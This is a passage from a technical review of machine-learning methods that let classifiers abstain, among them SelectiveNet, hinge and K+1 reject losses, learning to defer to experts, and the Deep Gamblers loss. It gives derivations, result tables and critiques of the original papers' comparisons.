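| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| Ordinary network, softmax response | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.89 |

The SelectiveNet paper concludes that the network trained for a given coverage is nearly optimal at that coverage, since its risk is always within the error margins of the best one. That is true, but most of the other networks are also close to the best. The specialised network has the lowest average risk in only one of the five columns, at 75% coverage. At both 80% and 85%, the network trained for 90% has the lowest average risk.

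A single network trained for 80% coverage would have done almost as well as all five. Its risks are 0.34%, 0.55%, 0.86%, 1.42% and 2.40%, compared with 0.32%, 0.48%, 0.86%, 1.43% and 2.43% for the specialists, and it beats the ordinary network at every coverage. Specialisation seems to matter only when a network is used at a coverage far from the one it was trained for. The network trained for 90% has a risk of 0.51% at 70% coverage, which is worse than softmax response, and the network trained for 70% is the weakest of the five at 90%. Even these differences are small. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% misclassifies about 13 more images out of 7,000 than the specialist does.

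This weakens the exam analogy. Alice's plan works because her study time is short, but a network that can fit nearly all its training images has no such shortage. If its probabilities are accurate, the same ranking of the inputs is best at every coverage. Most of SelectiveNet's advantage over the threshold on CIFAR-10 comes from something other than training for the exact coverage at which one uses it.

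Geifman and El-Yaniv also looked for specialisation inside the network using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They plotted the body's last layer for a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage and for an ordinary network. In the ordinary network, even the rejected images formed fairly clear groups by class. In SelectiveNet, most of the rejected images lay in one central cluster, with airplanes, ships and birds mixed together. They suggest that the network saves its capacity for the images it will answer. But they also note that such a cluster makes the gate's job easier, which would be enough to explain why it forms. The gate's gradient also passes through the body, and it pushes the body towards features that group the rejected images together, whether or not this helps the classifier.

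### Real decisions during training

In training, a gate value of 0.7 weights an example's loss by 0.7, but at test time the system either answers or abstains. Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, tried to remove this difference by using binary decisions during training too. They treat g(x) as the probability of accepting and draw a random decision for each example.

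Random yes-or-no draws normally block gradient descent, just as error counts do. The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around this by moving the randomness outside the network. Let a be the gate's output before the sigmoid. Adding random noise N from the logistic distribution and accepting when a + N > 0 gives acceptance with probability exactly g. (The paper uses two separate noise terms from the Gumbel distribution, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and their difference is logistic.) The forward pass uses this hard decision. The backward pass pretends that the decision was the smooth quantity

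sigmoid((a + N)/τ),

which has a useful derivative. The temperature τ starts high and falls during training, so that the smooth version comes closer to the hard one. On ImageNet-100 it started at 5 and shrank by 1.5% every five epochs, which leaves it at about 0.8 after the full 600 epochs. The gradients were therefore still those of a fairly soft gate at the end.

The method keeps the rest of SelectiveNet, including the penalty, the auxiliary head and the percentile calibration. Replacing gᵢ with a random 0 or 1 whose mean is gᵢ does not change the expected values of Σ gᵢℓᵢ and Σ gᵢ. With a large batch, the loss is therefore nearly the same, and the gate still sorts inputs by whether their loss is below the same cut-off. The method adds noise, which may act as regularisation, and a different path for the gradient.

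Salem and colleagues compared their method only with SelectiveNet. Feng and colleagues provide the missing baseline, an ordinary classifier with the same architecture (ResNet-34) trained on the same 100 classes. The table gives the selective risk in per cent.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Gumbel-softmax | Ordinary classifier, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.93 | 13.84 | 14.32 |
| 90% | 11.32 | 10.24 | 8.96 |
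| 80% | 7.41 | 6.67 | 4.99 |
| 70% | 4.14 | 3.97 | 2.83 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.21 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

Random decisions helped at 80% and 90% coverage and made little difference below that. The ordinary classifier was less accurate at full coverage but had a clearly lower risk from 90% down to 60%. The two groups used different training schedules, which may explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because SelectiveNet also did worse than the threshold in Feng and colleagues' own experiments, where its risk was 6.00% at 80% coverage. So on a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, the learned gate ranked inputs worse than a score that needs no training.

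### Predicting numbers instead of classes

A network that predicts a number has no softmax layer, so it has no confidence score. The analysis of the loss still applies, with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but here the gate estimates something that no other part of the network provides.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on 1,030 samples of concrete, predicting each one's strength from its ingredients and age. At 80% coverage, the mean squared error was 30.5 with SelectiveNet and 35.5 with the method that runs the network repeatedly. The paper's text gives the advantage as 26.81% to 30.48%, but these are the squared errors at 50% and 80% coverage, copied from the wrong column. The actual advantage below 90% coverage is 7% to 17%. Salem and colleagues later found that lowering the learning rate over time substantially improved SelectiveNet. Their version had an error of 17.6 at 60%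 coverage, compared with 27.1 for the original. Their own method reached 13.7, and it also beat SelectiveNet at every coverage on California house prices.

The best evidence for a learned gate comes from *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026), which trains a network to output an interval that should contain the true value and a best guess inside it. Interval width, the obvious score for rejection, was good at predicting large errors in the best guess, but wide intervals were less likely than narrow ones to miss the true value. Rubi and Katz therefore trained two SelectiveNet-style gates, one on the interval's loss and one on the best guess's loss, and compared them with width using the same predictor. The learned gates did better on all 18 tabular datasets, closing a median of 87% of the gap between width and a perfect selector. The advantage disappeared on problems with almost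 no noise, and the method still needs a new model for each target.

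## A reject label with a stated cost

With SelectiveNet, the user chooses a coverage. The direct methods instead started with a penalty c for each rejection and included it in the loss of a single function. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) did this for two classes in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*.

### One score with a middle range

The labels are again y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f(x) gives the answer, but a score close to zero now means "reject". The starting point is the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − z), where z = y·f(x) is positive if the sign is right. The exact minimiser of this loss is +1 wherever the positive class is more likely, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, and −1 elsewhere, so it can't separate doubtful inputs from clear ones.

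Bartlett and Wegkamp make the loss steeper for scores with the wrong sign:

- 0 if z ≥ 1
- 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- 1 − az if z < 0, where a = (1 − c)/c

At c = 0.2 the extra slope a is 4. At c = 0.5 it is 1, which gives back the ordinary hinge loss.

Let η be the probability of the positive class at x. The expected loss at x consists of straight pieces that meet at f(x) = −1, 0 and 1, so one of these three scores always minimises it. The expected losses there are η/c, 1 and (1 − η)/c. Multiplied by c, they become η, c and 1 − η, which are the expected costs of predicting negative, rejecting and predicting positive. Minimising the expected loss therefore gives the decision with the lowest expected cost, as Chow's rule does. With c = 0.2 and η = 0.7, the three losses are 3.5, 1 and 1.5, so the best score is zero and the classifier rejects. At η = 0.9 they are 4.5, 1 and 0.5, so it predicts positive.

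A score fitted to data is hardly ever exactly zero, so in practice the classifier rejects when |f(x)| ≤ δ. The best guarantee comes from δ = ½, where the excess cost is at most 2c times the excess loss. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, derived a related loss that estimates probabilities only near the two cut-offs of Chow's rule. (Papers use the name "double hinge" for both losses.)

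*Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (2013) describes such a classifier as two parallel surfaces with the rejection area in between. The classifier can reject only inputs whose scores fall in a band centered on zero. Gangrade and colleagues object to this restriction.

How much this matters depends on f. An unrestricted f loses nothing, because Chow's rule for two classes is itself a symmetric band, from η = c to η = 1 − c. A linear f can lose a lot, as in the 2016 example where the coin-flip labels lay far from the boundary. A kernel method or a network is in between, because its score can approach zero anywhere in the input space, so the inputs it rejects can form a region of almost any shape.

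The symmetry is a more serious problem when one kind of error is worse than the other. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each class and trains two score functions instead of one. An input is ambiguous if both classifiers accept it.

### Hinge losses for more than two classes

Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) found the exact condition under which minimising a convex two-class loss leads to Chow's rule. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, point out that logistic regression and least squares qualify because both methods estimate the class probabilities. But they argue that estimating these probabilities is more than the problem requires, and looked for hinge-type losses that work with K classes.

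Two of their three losses were already in use for ordinary classification. The Crammer–Singer loss gives each class a score uₖ and charges

max(0, 1 + maxⱼ≠ᵧ uⱼ − uᵧ),

so it is zero only if the true class beats every rival by at least 1. The classifier rejects when the gap between the top two scores is small. The one-vs-all hinge loss pushes the true class's score above 1 and the others below −1, and the classifier rejects when no score is high enough.

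Both losses are consistent for classification with rejection at c = 0.5, although neither is consistent for ordinary classification with more than two classes. Take the Crammer–Singer loss, and suppose the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Equal scores give an expected loss of 1, while a lead of 1 for the likeliest class gives 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. The best scores are tied, so they can't be used to choose a label. But Chow's rule rejects this input at c = 0.5, because no class has a probability above 0.5. If the likeliest class instead has a probability of 0.7, a lead of 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.6, and the classifier answers, as Chow's rule requires.

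The third loss, called binary encoded predictions (BEP), needs only about log₂ K scores for K classes. With four classes, there are two scores, and each combination of their signs stands for one class. The classifier rejects if either score is close to zero. The reject option makes it possible to use so few scores, since a consistent convex loss without one needs at least K − 1.

For all three losses, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most a constant times the excess loss. The constant is 1 for Crammer–Singer and BEP at the best cut-off, and ½ for one-vs-all. Weighting the two kinds of error differently extends the result to any c below 0.5, and with two classes all three losses then reduce to Bartlett and Wegkamp's. The guarantees don't cover c above 0.5, where several classes can have a probability above 1 − c and the classifier has to find the largest as well as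 check whether any class exceeds that threshold. At lower values of c, the check is enough because at most one class can exceed it. With more than two classes, rejection can still be worthwhile when c is above 0.5, so the limit excludes some useful cases.

They tested the losses with kernel methods. The table gives the error when each method rejects 20% of inputs, and the time to train the final model and run it on the test set.

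| Data set (classes) | Error, Crammer–Singer | Error, one-vs-all | Error, BEP | Time, Crammer–Singer | Time, one-vs-all | Time, BEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satimage (6) | 5.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2,153 s | 76 s | 44 s |
| covertype (7) | 23.6% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 47,974 s | 23,709 s | 6,786 s |
| yeast (10) | 34.5% | 26.0% | 29.7% | 5 s | 7 s | 2 s |
| letter (26) | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 9,608 s | 1,055 s | 313 s |

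One-vs-all was usually the most accurate, and BEP was the fastest. BEP did poorly with linear functions, which have trouble separating the arbitrary groups of classes that share a sign. The experiments left out logistic regression with a threshold, so they don't show whether avoiding probability estimates helped.

### One more softmax output

Neural networks for classification normally use cross-entropy, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, adapted it to rejection. Their network has K + 1 outputs, and the softmax runs over all of them. The general form of their loss weights the negative log of each output by how much cheaper that decision is than the most expensive one. With a fixed rejection cost, the true class costs 0 and gets weight 1, a wrong class costs 1 and gets weight 0, and rejection costs c and gets weight 1 − c. The loss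 is therefore

−log pᵧ − (1 − c)·log p_reject.

In effect, every training example carries the label "reject" with weight 1 − c, alongside its true class.

Mao and colleagues derive the same form from the rejection loss itself. For any decision, that loss equals

[decision ≠ y] + (1 − c)·[decision ≠ reject] − (1 − c),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A correct answer gives 0, a wrong one 1 and a rejection c. Replacing each bracket with the matching cross-entropy term, and dropping the constant, gives the loss above.

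The minimiser follows in a few lines. Let ηₖ be the true probability of class k at x. The expected loss at x is

−Σ ηₖ log pₖ − (1 − c)·log p_reject.

The weights ηₖ and 1 − c add up to 2 − c. A weighted sum of negative logs is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights, and the outputs must sum to 1. So

pₖ = ηₖ/(2 − c) and p_reject = (1 − c)/(2 − c).

The reject output is largest when 1 − c exceeds every ηₖ, which is Chow's rule. Unlike the hinge losses, this one works for any c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.2, the ideal outputs are as follows.

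| True class probabilities | Class outputs | Reject output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.39, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.44 | reject |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.44 | reject |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.44 | class 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.56, 0, 0 | 0.44 | class 1 |

The ideal reject output is a threshold that the class outputs must exceed. It is the same for every input, so it carries no information about how hard an input is. Ranking inputs by the reject output alone would give an input with two equally likely classes the same rank as one whose class is certain. In a real network the reject output does vary, but with this loss that variation is a departure from the ideal, and nothing guarantees that it follows difficulty.

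Dividing each class output by the sum of the class outputs recovers the true probabilities. In the first row, 0.39/0.56 is 0.7. A perfectly trained network of this kind therefore contains an ordinary classifier and makes the same decisions as a softmax-response threshold of 1 − c. It can outperform the threshold only when training is imperfect.

### A thin margin between answering and rejecting

Imperfect training may well make things worse, because the margin between answering and rejecting is small. At the minimum of the loss, the logit of the likeliest class exceeds the reject logit by log(η/(1 − c)), where η is that class's probability. Even when η = 1, the margin is only −log(1 − c), which is 0.22 at c = 0.2 and 0.05 at c = 0.05.

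When c = 0.05, a reject logit that is too high by 0.06 makes the network reject every input, even those whose class is certain. A reject logit that is too low by 0.06 only lowers the cut-off from 95% to about 89%. When most inputs are easy, random errors in the reject logit therefore cause many more unnecessary rejections than unnecessary answers.

Some of Mozannar and Sontag's own results fit this pattern, although their experiments had no fixed cost. Rejected inputs went to an expert, and the weight on the reject term was 1 if the expert was right about the training example and 0 otherwise. The ideal network then rejects when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. A fixed cost c is the special case of an expert who is right with probability 1 − c on every input.

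In one experiment, the expert imitated human annotators who label CIFAR-10 images with about 95% accuracy, which is comparable to a rejection cost of 0.05. The network with the extra output classified 52% of the images without the expert, compared with 79% for a method that estimated the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately. The combined accuracy of network and expert was higher, at 96.3% against 95.1%. Mozannar and Sontag also highlight the network's 99.2% accuracy on the images it classified, against 96.1% for the other method. But the two methods classified very different shares of the images, so these last two accuracies don't show which method ranked images better.

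Their other CIFAR-10 test used artificial experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. The reject output beat the confidence method by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the gap grew to nearly eight points, 70.1% against 62.3%. They attribute the larger gap to sample size, because the confidence method has to train two networks. In this test the reject output had to learn which classes the expert knew. With a fixed cost it has to learn only a constant, so these gains may not carry over.

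They also tried giving the reject output its own network and got identical results, which is some evidence that it matters little whether rejection shares the classifier's layers.

The loss is still used, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) builds on it for experts whose accuracy changes over time. It has a known defect when used with experts, because the reject output divided by the sum of the class outputs should equal the expert's accuracy, but exceeds 1 whenever the reject output is above one half. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* lists a 2023 remedy by Cao, Mozannar and co-authors, an asymmetric softmax that can give valid probabilities.

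### One yes-or-no question per class

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* avoids both the extra output and the softmax. It trains K two-way classifiers, usually as the K outputs of one network. Each answers a single question: does this class have a probability above 1 − c? With scores gₖ and a two-class loss φ, such as the hinge loss, the training loss is

c·φ(gᵧ) + (1 − c)·Σⱼ≠ᵧ φ(−gⱼ).

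Missing the true class has weight c, and wrongly claiming another class has weight 1 − c. In the example with c = 0.2 and class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a "yes" for class 1 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and a "no" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. "No" has the lower expected loss for the other two classes too, so the system rejects.

It also rejects if two classifiers output "yes". With c below 0.5, this can't happen at the exact minimum because two classes can't both have a probability above one half, but it can happen with fitted classifiers.

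With the hinge loss, this is the one-vs-all loss of Ramaswamy and colleagues apart from a factor of 2. The new result is that the method follows Chow's rule for exactly those losses φ that work in ordinary two-class classification. These include losses that can't be used to estimate probabilities, such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), which never exceeds 1 and so limits the effect of a mislabelled example.

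The experiments compared the hinge and sigmoid versions with the K + 1 loss and with cross-entropy plus a threshold, at rejection costs from 0.1 to 0.4. On the multiclass data sets, cross-entropy had almost the same total cost at every rejection cost. Its networks were overconfident, even after temperature scaling, and failed to reject ambiguous inputs. The K + 1 loss did not have this problem, but it rejected more often than the other methods, which sometimes made it perform worse. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the sigmoid version usually had the lowest total cost.

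The cross-entropy result is weaker evidence against thresholds than it looks. The cut-off was fixed at 1 − c, so an overconfident network would answer too often even if it ranked every input correctly. The extra labelled data for tuning cross-entropy's temperature could have been used to set the cut-off directly. The comparison shows that an uncalibrated network shouldn't use the textbook threshold, but it doesn't show which method ranks inputs best.

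### Other losses for the reject label

The derivation by Mao and colleagues works with any good classification loss in place of cross-entropy. They study a family with a parameter μ, where μ = 1 is cross-entropy and μ = 2 is the mean absolute error. Between the two lies a compromise that Cao and co-authors used in 2022 with μ = 1.7. For μ from 1 up to 2 and K classes, Mao and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted functions,

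excess cost ≤ √(2(2 − c)·(K + 1)^(μ−1) × excess loss).

At μ = 1 the bound does not depend on the number of classes, and it is close to the one that Ni and colleagues proved for thresholding ordinary cross-entropy. At μ = 1.7 the bound is weaker by a factor of about 2.3 with ten classes and about 5 with a hundred.

They also propose a two-stage version. It trains the K class scores with ordinary cross-entropy, freezes them, and then trains only the reject score. Let r be the highest class score minus the reject score. The second stage minimises the same loss as their two-stage gating method, with r as the gate. The direct and gating formulations can express the same decisions, and here they also train the same way, differing only in how the network computes r, so their results are close. The table gives the total cost on test images.

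| Method | CIFAR-10 (c = 0.05) | CIFAR-100 (c = 0.15) | SVHN (c = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject label, μ = 1 | 4.48% | 10.40% | 1.61% |
| Reject label, μ = 1.7 | 3.62% | 14.99% | 2.16% |
| Reject label, two-stage | 3.22% | 9.54% | 0.93% |
| Gate, two-stage | 3.31% | 9.23% | 0.94% |
| Reject everything | 5% | 15% | 3% |

At μ = 1.7, the network did no better on CIFAR-100 than one that rejects every image. Mao and colleagues link this to the fact that the bound grows with the number of classes. A more direct cause may be that losses close to the mean absolute error have small gradients, which also limited the performance of the group's one-stage gate.

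Mao and colleagues attribute the success of the two-stage method to its behaviour when some function in the family makes no errors. Mozannar and co-authors showed in 2023 that minimising the K + 1 cross-entropy over such a family can still leave errors. Liu and colleagues recall a similar result for ordinary classification, where minimising a consistent loss over linear functions leaves errors on data that a line separates perfectly. In the K + 1 case, errors can remain because a model that separates the classes can't minimise the loss by scaling up its scores, which would bring ordinary cross-entropy to zero. At c = 0.2, the K + 1 loss is lowest at outputs of 0.56 and 0.44, and scaling up the scores moves the outputs away from those values. The two-stage method doesn't have this defect, and Mao and colleagues consider their image experiments close to the error-free case.

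The thin margin is a second possible explanation. If c = 0.05 and the classifier has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the ideal gap between the class and reject logits is 0.05 with the K + 1 loss. With the two-stage loss, the ideal r, like the ideal gate score, is ½·log(0.05/0.001), or about 2, so small errors in the reject score do much less harm. If this explanation is right, the two-stage method should help most when c is small. Its cost was 42% lower than that of the μ = 1 loss on SVHN, which had the smallest c, 28% lower on CIFAR-10 and 8% lower on CIFAR-100, which had the largest. Three data sets are too few to confirm the explanation, and the networks and numbers of classes also differed.

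## Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training: a reject output without a stated cost

The K + 1 loss of Mozannar and Sontag needs a rejection cost before training, and its ideal reject output is the same for every input. A year earlier, *Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had trained a network with the same K + 1 outputs, using a loss that contains no rejection cost and is meant to give harder inputs a higher reject output. After training, users set a threshold on the reject output, so one network can be used at any coverage.

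### A horse race with money held back

The loss comes from betting. A gambler has one unit of money and K horses to choose from. A winning horse pays o units for each unit bet on it, and the gambler may hold some money back. Let the class outputs pₖ be the bets and p_reject the money held back. If horse y wins, the gambler ends up with o·p_y + p_reject. Over many races these amounts multiply, so the gambler does best in the long run by maximising the average of their logarithm. Dividing by o changes the logarithm only by a constant, which gives the gambler's loss:

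−log(p_y + p_reject/o).

With nothing held back, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose three horses have winning probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the payoff is 2. A gambler who bets everything on the favourite is ruined the first time it loses. Splitting all the money across the horses in proportion to their probabilities, which is the best policy under cross-entropy, shrinks it by about 12% per race in the long run. Betting 0.4 of the money on the favourite and holding back 0.6 grows it by about 9% per race.

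Ziyin and colleagues prove that the payoff o is only useful between 1 and K, the number of horses. If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should hold back everything. If o is above K, betting evenly on all the horses guarantees a profit, so the gambler should hold back nothing. With ten horses and a payoff of 12, for example, one unit spread evenly returns 1.2 whichever horse wins.

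### The ideal reject output

Let p be the probability of the likeliest class, and suppose the network bets on that class alone. The expected loss is

−p·log(1 − p_reject + p_reject/o) − (1 − p)·log(p_reject/o).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p_reject = (1 − p)·o/(o − 1).

At o = 2 and p = 0.7, this is 0.6, as in the race above. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up paper on the same loss, derives this formula for two-class problems. It also proves that the network should hold back everything when p is below 1/o.

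If the formula always applied, the reject output would rank inputs by their probability of error, as Chow's rule requires. A user with a rejection cost c could accept the classifier's prediction whenever p_reject was below c·o/(o − 1), which is 0.4 for c = 0.2 and o = 2.

But when the payoff is above 2, it can pay to bet on a second class as well. A class k with true probability ηₖ deserves a bet as long as o·ηₖ is greater than the money held back. If the network bets on n classes with a total probability of P, the ideal reject output is

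p_reject = (1 − P)·o/(o − n).

Ziyin and colleagues selected a payoff of o = 2.2 for CIFAR-10. With that payoff and class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, betting half a unit on each of the two possible classes returns 1.1 whichever is right. That is more than the one unit bet, so the ideal reject output is 0. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the ideal reject output is 0.73, even though the classifier has a 40% chance of error on both inputs.

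Ziyin and colleagues mention that one can find the ideal score from the loss without training a network. The table shows scores found this way for a ten-class problem, where any class not listed has probability zero.

| Class probabilities | Chance of error | Reject output, o = 1.8 | Reject output, o = 2.2 | Reject output, o = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 5% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
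| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.6, the rest spread evenly over nine classes | 40% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 67% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a payoff of 6, a pure guess among three classes gets the same reject output as a certain answer. Chow's rule treats the three inputs with a 40% error chance alike, but the gambler's loss does so only at payoffs below 2. Just above 2, there are few exceptions. At a payoff of 2.2, the runner-up class gets a bet only if it holds more than five-sixths of the probability left over from the top class, as when an image could be a cat or a dog but nothing else. At a payoff of 6, it needs only more than a fifth.

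We can still recover the probability of error from an ideal network's outputs. For every class that receives a bet, pₖ + p_reject/o equals the class's true probability. In both examples at o = 2.2, this sum is 0.6 for the top class.

These calculations fit the CIFAR-10 experiments, where networks with lower payoffs learned to reject better but their results varied more. Ziyin and colleagues report that at high payoffs the reject outputs became so small that numerical error affected them.

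### The collapse into constant abstention

On CIFAR-10, every network trained with a payoff below 6.3 ended up abstaining on all images. Networks trained with a payoff of 6.3 or more did at least as well as ordinary ones.

Constant abstention is far from the best solution on CIFAR-10, where most labels are easy to predict, so the problem lies in how training gets started. The gradient of the loss raises the reject score on an example whenever

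p_y/(1 − p_reject) < 1/o,

that is, whenever the true class has less than a 1/o share of the money bet. An untrained network with ten classes puts about a tenth of its bets on each class. Every example therefore pushes the reject score up at first, whatever its label. If all eleven outputs start out equal, the push is almost five times as strong at o = 2.2 as at o = 6.3.

Once the network puts nearly all its probability on the reject output, the gradient on the true class's score is about (o − 1)·p_y. This is close to zero because p_y is tiny, so the network can barely learn the classes. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* also describes this vanishing gradient.

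Ziyin and colleagues avoided the collapse with a warm start. For payoffs below 6.3 on CIFAR-10, they trained with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then switched to the gambler's loss. They used 50 such epochs on SVHN for payoffs below 6.0, and 50 on Cats vs. Dogs for every payoff. By the switch, the true class has a share well above 1/o on most training images, so training on most of them lowers the reject score. The payoffs they selected were 2.2, 2.6 and 2.0, so all three of their best networks began as ordinary classifiers.

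The 2020 follow-up instead computes a payoff for each input from the current class outputs:

o = (Σ pₖ)² / Σ pₖ².

This equals K when the bets are all equal, and 1 when they are all on one class. For an untrained network with equal bets, the initial gradient on the reject score is therefore exactly zero, and the payoff falls as the network becomes more confident. The paper tested the rule on noisy labels, not on abstention. With 80% of the MNIST digit labels corrupted, the adaptive payoff gave 95.0% test accuracy, compared with 46.7% for a fixed one.

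### The original results

Ziyin and colleagues used the same three image datasets and type of network as the SelectiveNet paper, and copied the other methods' results from it. The table gives the selective risk, in per cent, of their best single network on each dataset (DG) and of an ordinary network with a softmax-response threshold (SR).

| Coverage | CIFAR-10, DG | CIFAR-10, SR | SVHN, DG | SVHN, SR | Cats vs. Dogs, DG | Cats vs. Dogs, SR |
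|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12 | 6.79 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.58 |
| 95% | 3.49 | 4.55 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 90% | 2.19 | 2.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.09 | 1.78 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.52 | 0.63 | – | – | – | – |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.42 | – | – | – | – |

The gambler's network had a lower risk than SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at every coverage from 80% to 95%, though on SVHN the difference never exceeded 0.06 percentage points. SelectiveNet was better on CIFAR-10 at 75% and 70% coverage, and on Cats vs. Dogs at 80%. Ziyin and colleagues attribute the Cats vs. Dogs result to chance, because the network that did best on the validation images happened to be one of the worst on the test images.

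The comparison is confounded on two of the three datasets because the gambler's network was more accurate before it rejected anything. On CIFAR-10, its error at full coverage was 6.12%, against 6.79% for the ordinary network. A more accurate classifier usually has a lower selective risk too, even if it ranks its answers no better. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to the relative improvements. On CIFAR-10, the error is 10% lower at full coverage and 37% lower at 80% coverage, which suggests that ranking also improved, though the advantage is gone by 70% coverage.

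SVHN gives the cleaner comparison because the two networks were about equally accurate at full coverage. The gambler's network still made fewer errors than the thresholded network at the lower coverages, but at 90% coverage the difference was only 13 errors per 10,000 answers.

The search for a payoff may have contributed to the higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Ziyin and colleagues trained 40 networks, with payoffs from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2, and kept the one with the best accuracy on 2,000 validation images. They list not having to retrain as an advantage over SelectiveNet, but this applies only once the payoff has been chosen. Choosing a separate payoff for each coverage didn't reliably help. For 95% coverage on CIFAR-10, the best payoff on the validation images was 6.0, which gave a test risk of 3.76%, compared with 3.49% for the network they had chosen for all coverages. The payoff still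 needs tuning in later work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) selected it separately for each dataset and confidence score, and their choices on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.2 to 10.

The payoff of 2.0 for Cats vs. Dogs is also odd because it equals the number of classes. Holding back a unit therefore has exactly the same result as splitting it evenly between the two classes, so the loss is the same for every reject output from 0 to 2(1 − p), as long as the bets adjust to match. Minimizing the loss only sets a ceiling on the reject output, and where the reject output falls below that ceiling depends on how training proceeds.

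### Is the learned score what matters?

Ziyin and colleagues credited their loss with giving the network a better internal representation of the data, and did not consider the learned rejection score the core of their method. Their evidence comes from two small networks trained on MNIST, one with the ordinary loss and one with the gambler's loss. In a t-SNE plot of the ordinary network's second-to-last layer, the clusters for 4 and 9, 3 and 5, and 2 and 7 ran into each other, while the gambler's network separated the digits by wide gaps. When they ranked images by the gambler's network's softmax response, they rejected almost the same images as when they used its reject output.

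The overlap in rejected images is more informative than the t-SNE plots, which don't preserve distances reliably. Comparing two networks can't show that the representation caused the lower risk, but if the two scores reject nearly the same images, the reject output can't account for much of the gain. Feng and colleagues later tested this on larger problems.

The loss could improve the classifier by making it learn less from highly uncertain examples. Suppose o = 2.2, the network holds back 0.6, and it bets 0.1 of the remaining 0.4 on the true class. The gradient on the true class's score is then 0.17, against 0.75 under cross-entropy for the same class outputs rescaled to sum to 1. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that learning more from certain data and less from uncertain data explains why many of their networks were more accurate than ordinary ones. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of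 Noisy Labels* reports a large effect of this kind on MNIST with 80% of the labels corrupted. A network trained with cross-entropy memorised all the training labels and reached 19% test accuracy, while one trained with the gambler's loss reached 76%.

In one test, the reject output itself seemed to do something new. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small network to separate two overlapping clouds of points centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a third cloud at (5, −5) to the test data. The reject output picked out this cloud early, while a score based on entropy did so only after rejecting most of the other points. However, the new cloud lies on the line that separates the two classes, where even a perfect classifier of the original clouds would give both classes equal probability. The test therefore doesn't show how the reject output would treat unfamiliar points far to one side of that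 line, such as (5, 5).

### Self-adaptive training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) kept the extra output but dropped the payoff in *Self-Adaptive Training*. They argued that earlier methods gave the network no explicit signal about when to abstain, so they derived one from the network's own past predictions.

The idea came from work on noisy labels. Huang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 40% of the labels. Partway through training, it predicted the correct class for over 80% of the training images, although only about 60% of their labels were correct. Its predictions were more accurate than the labels until it memorised the wrong labels too.

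Self-adaptive training therefore stores a target for each training image. The target t starts as the given label, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In the abstention experiments, each epoch then moved it slightly towards the network's output p:

t ← 0.99·t + 0.01·p.

The loss on an example with label y is

−t_y·log p_y − (1 − t_y)·log p_reject.

If the network predicts an image's label confidently throughout training, t_y stays near 1 and the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy. If it keeps giving the label a low probability, t_y falls and the image increasingly trains the network to reject. The weight on the reject output therefore differs from image to image, unlike in the K + 1 loss.

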